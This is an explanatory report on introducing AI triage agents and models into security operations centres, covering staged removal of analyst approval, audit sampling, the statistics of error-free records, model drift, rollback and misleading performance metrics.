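In Bono's trial, analysts with less than a year of experience found 8 to 9 percentage points more of the phishing emails than their seniors. Bono thinks this is because juniors handle reported phishing every day, but he didn't measure practice, so this is only a plausible explanation. If he is right, recent practice at a task matters more than seniority, and analysts who hand the phishing queue to an agent will gradually lose the skill they need to check its work. The same worry exists in medicine, where the evidence is not much better. *Large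 language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees may stop forming their own hypotheses if they use a model as an answer engine, but the warning rests partly on opinion and survey papers.

One counterargument is that routine triage involves less judgement than it seems to. Leehealey, an executive at the security-platform company Strike48, argues that analysts spend much of their time gathering context, and that agents can do this while people concentrate on the decision, but he gives no data. A field study cited by Ndichu and colleagues partly fits his description. Over ten months, 45 analysts put 3,090 questions to GPT-4, mostly to understand what they were looking at rather than to have it make high-stakes decisions.

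Novices gained the most in the Copilot trial, but it can't show whether they learned anything, because Edelman and colleagues measured what they could do with Copilot open. To find out, someone would have to take Copilot away after a few months and test them again, alongside colleagues who had worked without it.

How much junior analysts learn depends on what a SOC does with the time it saves. They may learn faster by working on harder cases beside an experienced colleague than by closing false alarms, but they won't get those cases if the SOC uses that time to hire fewer juniors. Analysts also learn something different from hard cases, since those who see only the alerts that software flagged as suspicious get a poor sense of how often a strange sign-in is just someone on holiday.

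A SOC can keep some of the practice by giving each junior analyst a random sample of routine alerts with the software's verdict hidden. At two minutes each, 15 alerts take half an hour of a shift. A senior analyst can then go through the alerts where the junior's verdict differed from the software's with the junior, and the software will be wrong on some of them.

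## Testing automation before and after a gate is removed

A SOC can remove an approval gate in stages and check the results of each stage before it starts the next. For the playbook that isolates the payroll laptop, the stages could look like this:

| Stage | What the software does | What the SOC measures |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Decides past incidents again | Attacks missed, healthy laptops isolated |
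| Shadow mode | Decides live incidents but only records the decision | Agreement with analysts, failed lookups, isolations per day |
| Approval of every action | Proposes the isolation to an analyst | Refusals and their reasons, isolations later reversed |
| Automatic action on a narrow class | Isolates the laptop and tells an analyst | Reversals, time to reverse, attacks found in audits |
| Return to approval, if results worsen | Proposes again | Cause of the errors, results of a new replay |

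### From replay to automatic action

Replay takes few resources and can expose a bad model before it affects anyone. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a neural network for security data, replayed 1.6 million alerts from simulated networks, grouped into 47,064 records. With time to review a quarter of the records each hour, analysts who followed the model's ranking would have seen only 6.0% of the records linked to attacks. Sorting by the number of alerts would have shown them 42.4%, and picking at random about 25%. The model had little information, since it received only detection signatures and rough counts.

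A replay must also exclude information that wasn't available at the time. For example, a reputation service may list the sign-in address as malicious today because of the attack being replayed. When Turcotte and colleagues tested AACT, the Sophos triage model, on public data, they assumed that each analyst's verdict arrived 1 to 16 minutes after the alert, a range based on real triage times at Sophos. Instant verdicts would have given the model information that no live system has.

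In shadow mode, analysts can't see the software's decisions and so can't copy them, which makes their agreement with the software better evidence than an approval. But shadow mode can't show how isolation affects a laptop or whether the undo playbook works, so the SOC should try both on a test device.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the cautious introduction of an agent that investigates tickets (cases) at a large university's SOC. Two researchers who worked there as analysts used it first. For the last four months of the 14-month study, they also offered it to analysts with at least six months' experience. The agent could only read data, so a failed run wasted time but changed nothing.

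Analysts used at least part of the agent's draft report on 91% of 108 tickets, but they agreed with its verdict on only 67% and deleted its recommended action in about a third of cases. A SOC that measured only how often analysts used the drafts could easily conclude that the agent was ready to act alone. Many of the disagreements arose because the agent lacked a fact about the local network. Analysts closed 26 of its "uncertain" findings as harmless, and 15 of those involved a tunnelling service that is normal on a network where students run their own devices.

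The first class of responses to run without approval should be narrow enough for the earlier results to apply to it. For example, the playbook might automatically isolate ordinary laptops during working hours if both alerts arrive within an hour, but still require approval for servers and the payroll team's laptops.

Before allowing isolations to run without analyst approval, the SOC should write down what would make it require approval again. Suppose it expects one wrong isolation in 1,000. If that rate is correct, the chance of two or more in the first 100 is less than 0.5%, so two wrong isolations in the first 100 would be a sensible trigger for returning to approval.

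### What a clean record supports

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*

If analysts approve n automated responses without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n, where 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996) rounded up. Thus 300 approvals without an error support an error rate below 1%, and 3,000 support a rate below 0.1%. A single error among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

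Small tests provide very little evidence. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports perfect precision and recall for a language-model agent on six synthetic alerts, and concludes that such triage can reduce missed detections. With no errors in six cases, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the error rate is 39%. The simple rules in the same test had a recall of 75% because they missed one of four attacks, so the comparison depends on a single alert.

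The university's figures imply that analysts accepted all 38 of the agent's "benign" verdicts. Even if all 38 were correct, the upper bound on the error rate for such verdicts is nearly 8%. Banstola and colleagues also point out that the analysts chose which tickets to give the agent, and that they weren't independent judges of its accuracy because they had read its reasoning.

Similar alerts provide less evidence than the same number of different ones. If one IT repair triggers 300 alerts and the playbook handles them all correctly, it has been tested on only one situation. In the telecoms data that Ghifiardi and Rachman used, 74,909 alerts had 503 distinct combinations of inputs. If a playbook handled every alert correctly, the upper bound on its error rate would be 0.004% if the alerts were independent, but 0.6% if each combination counted once.

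When attacks are rare, software can also have a clean record because none of the alerts it handled belonged to an attack. If one alert in 10,000 belongs to an attack, software that closes every alert has a 74% chance of closing 3,000 without a mistake. To show that the software misses fewer than 1% of attacks, a SOC would need to see it catch 300 in a row, which would take about 3 million alerts at this rate.

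*Carbon Filter* (2024) describes a production system that groups alerts by command line. It reportedly removes 82% of false alerts and misclassifies at most 0.1% of malicious ones. A test would need about 3,000 independent malicious alerts to support the 0.1% figure, even if the system missed none of them. A vendor with hundreds of millions of customer alerts may have that many, but a single SOC almost certainly doesn't. A SOC can add cases by staging attacks, but only of the kinds its staff think of.

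The approval record is even weaker evidence when analysts approve actions without checking them. If they refuse only a share *c* of wrong actions, the bound on the error rate becomes roughly *3/(c × n)*. Analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial rejected 46% of the wrong "malicious" verdicts. At that rate, the bound after 300 approvals with no refusals is 2.2%. If analysts catch only 5% of wrong actions, it is 20%. The SOC can estimate *c* by inserting test recommendations that are known to be wrong.

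### Alerts that never get a label

Pietraszek, who studied alert classifiers at IBM, assumed that analysts review most alerts promptly and so supply the labels a model needs. Automatic closure breaks that assumption, because analysts seldom look at the alerts the software closes. If the software closes an alert about a real attack, the training data usually won't include a label that corrects the error.

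*APHRODITE*, a paper on reducing false alarms, describes a scheme that counts an alert as a false positive if nobody gives feedback within a set period. If nobody read the alert for a real attack, a model trained on these records would treat that attack as an example of harmless activity.

Imagine 1,000 foreign sign-ins a month, of which 20 are attacks. The model closes 900 of them, including 10 attacks, and analysts correctly label the other 100. The next model's training data depends on what the SOC does with the 900:

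| Treatment of the 900 closures | Attacks in the data | Sign-ins in the data | Apparent attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them all as harmless | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Leave them out | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Audit one in ten and give each audited case a weight of 10 | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |

Only the last row matches the true rate of 2%. In the first row, the next model learns that attacks are half as common as they are. It may then close more sign-ins and miss more attacks, which makes sign-ins look even safer in the following round and raises the model's confidence without improving its accuracy.

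Leaving the closures out stops this loop but makes foreign sign-ins look five times as dangerous as they are. The audit corrects both errors. An analyst investigates a random 90 of the 900 closures and finds, on average, one of the ten attacks that the model closed. Each attack found counts as ten because the audit samples a tenth of the closures.

Random checks of this kind are an old idea. According to *APHRODITE*, Pietraszek's classifier regularly passed a random selection of alerts to an analyst instead of processing them itself. Sophos combines two of the treatments in the table by leaving AACT's closures out of training and adding a sample that analysts have checked. It takes the sample before AACT closes the alerts, so analysts can still respond if one of them is an attack.

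Labels can be missing even without automatic closure. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* notes that analysts don't grade every type of incident, which biases the models Microsoft trains on those grades.

### How many closures to audit

A SOC whose software closes 2,000 alerts a day may want evidence that fewer than one closure in 1,000 is wrong. Under the 3/n rule, it needs 3,000 audits without an error, or 100 a day for 30 days. At two minutes each, the audits take more than three hours a day. If a proper check takes ten minutes, they take nearly 17 hours a day, about the full shifts of two analysts.

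Even if the audit finds no wrong closures, there could still have been up to 60 that month. If the auditors find two, the best estimate is 40 and the upper bound is about 126. The SOC may decide that this many errors is too many for alerts about sign-ins to payroll accounts but acceptable for alerts about blocked advertising software.

It is more efficient to audit more alerts of the types where mistakes are likely or serious, but auditors then need to weight each type's error rate by its share of closures to get the overall rate. Suppose the software closes 9,900 routine alerts and 100 of a rare type. Auditors check 100 of each and find no errors among the routine alerts and ten among the rare ones. The raw error rate is 5%, but the rare type makes up only 1% of closures, so the weighted rate is 0.1%. Sophos samples every alert type equally. Turcotte and colleagues don't say whether they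 weighted the sample to get their false-negative rate of 1.36%.

An auditor should investigate the alert from scratch, without seeing the software's verdict, because an auditor who rereads the same summary will probably make the same mistake. The SOC can also review each confirmed attack for earlier alerts that the software closed. This takes little work, but it finds mistakes only for attacks that somebody eventually noticed.

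### When conditions change

Software that made no errors in spring may make them in autumn, because its accuracy can drift as the detection tools, staff and attackers change. At Sophos, the number of alerts sometimes jumped for a day, often because of a misconfigured rule or a failure to remove duplicates. A new SOC manager may want analysts to escalate every foreign sign-in, while the software still follows the old practice. *REFINE* criticises CORTEX, a multi-agent triage system, because its triage strategy can't update itself when the organisation's criteria change. Attackers may switch to the remote-support program that the IT department uses.

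Comparing the software's inputs or scores over time can reveal drift. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30% of alerts scored below 0.2 last month and 70% do today, the statistic is at least 0.4, and the cause is worth investigating. Ghifiardi and Rachman compared distributions in this way to explain why their models failed at a second organisation.

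The comparison needs no labels, so it can raise a warning on the first day. However, it won't detect an intruder whose activity looks just like last month's harmless alerts, so the SOC needs audits to catch those cases.

Before deployment, testing a model on alerts from after its training period gives some idea of how quickly its performance will decline. Ghifiardi and Rachman trained on 270 days of alerts and tested on the next 90. Ndichu and colleagues recommend testing alert filters chronologically and reporting how performance declines over time. If a model caught 97% of attacks in the first month after training but only 88% in the third, the SOC would know it has to retrain more often than every three months.

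### Versions and rollback

Before Microsoft uses each week's new Guided Response models, it compares them with earlier versions. A new model may score up to a few percentage points worse, because new detectors make the scores fluctuate. This is reasonable for a single week, but if each new model scored one point lower than the last, every model could pass the check and performance would still fall ten points in ten weeks. Comparing each version with a fixed older one on the same recent incidents would reveal the decline.

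A SOC needs to version its thresholds, prompts, detection rules and playbooks as well as its model, because a change to any of them can alter a decision just as much. The university's system recorded which prompt version and model each run used, which mattered because both changed during the study.

Any substantial change to the automation makes its earlier clean record weaker evidence, so a small SOC that retrains weekly will never collect 3,000 cases for one version. It can test each new version on recent audited cases before release and treat the longer record across versions as evidence about its retraining process.

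If a new version performs badly, restoring the old one may take only minutes, but that doesn't reopen the alerts that the faulty version closed. The SOC should run the old version on those alerts and reopen any that it would have escalated. For a system like AACT, which also reads analysts' recent decisions, the SOC also has to correct any wrong labels.

### Separate budgets for separate errors

An error budget is the number of errors that a SOC will tolerate in a period before it has to reduce automation. Missed attacks and wrongful containments need separate budgets, because in a combined total, a fall in one can hide a dangerous rise in the other.

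For example, the software might wrongly isolate eight laptops and miss two attacks in March, then wrongly isolate one laptop and miss nine attacks in April after a threshold change. Both months have ten errors, but at the earlier estimates of $500 per wrong isolation and $1 million per missed attack, the cost rises from about $2 million to about $9 million.

The two budgets also need different remedies. If the software has isolated too many healthy laptops, the SOC should require approval for isolation again. If it has missed too many attacks, requiring approval for isolation won't help, because the missed attacks never reach the approval gate. The SOC has to stop automatically closing the affected alert types and send those alerts back to analysts.

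Wrongful isolations are easy to count because the laptop's owner usually complains. For missed attacks, the SOC should compare the budget with the upper bound from its audits rather than the number it found. Otherwise it could stay within budget by auditing less.

Sophos sets the threshold below which AACT closes alerts based on the false-negative rate its users will accept. Turcotte and colleagues report that experts accepted 1.36%, given that analysts also mislabel more alerts as the queue grows. The argument is fair, but a SOC that relies on it should measure its own analysts' miss rate on the same kinds of alerts.

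### Response times and closure counts

Average response time can improve while real attacks wait longer. In this invented example, analysts used to spend an average of 30 minutes on each of 1,000 alerts. Software now closes 900 of them in ten seconds each, and the remaining 100, which include most of the attacks, take an hour each because the SOC has cut its staff:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
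| Average time for all alerts | 30 minutes | About 6 minutes |
| Time for an alert that reaches an analyst | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Time for an attack that the software wrongly closes | – | 10 seconds |

The last row lowers the average, so the software improves this measure every time it quickly closes an alert about a real attack. In *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, Vuksan (2026) uses the breach at the software company 3CX to argue that fast AI verdicts need stronger evidence.

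In the university study, the agent saved the heaviest users an estimated 30–50% of their time per ticket. That figure relies on analysts' own estimates of how long manual work takes, and nobody independently checked the verdicts. Sophos reports that AACT noticeably reduced the time to notify customers. This is a better measure because it covers threats that analysts confirmed, although it leaves out any threat that nobody reported to the customer.

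The number of alerts closed is an even weaker measure, since software that closes every alert gets the highest score. The number also rises when a faulty rule floods the queue with harmless alerts. The percentage closed depends on which alerts are included in the total. In the Sophos tests, one threshold removed 34% of alerts, or about 74% if the total included alerts that AACT had already closed in live use.

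Ndichu and colleagues recommend measuring how much a filter shrinks the queue at a fixed false-negative rate. With that rate fixed, a vendor can't improve the figure by letting more attacks through. The SOC can measure response time from the first alert to containment, for confirmed attacks only, and report the slowest cases as well as the median. It should include attacks discovered late. If the software closes a sign-in alert in ten seconds and an auditor discovers an intruder in the payroll account 12 days later, the response time is at least 12 days.
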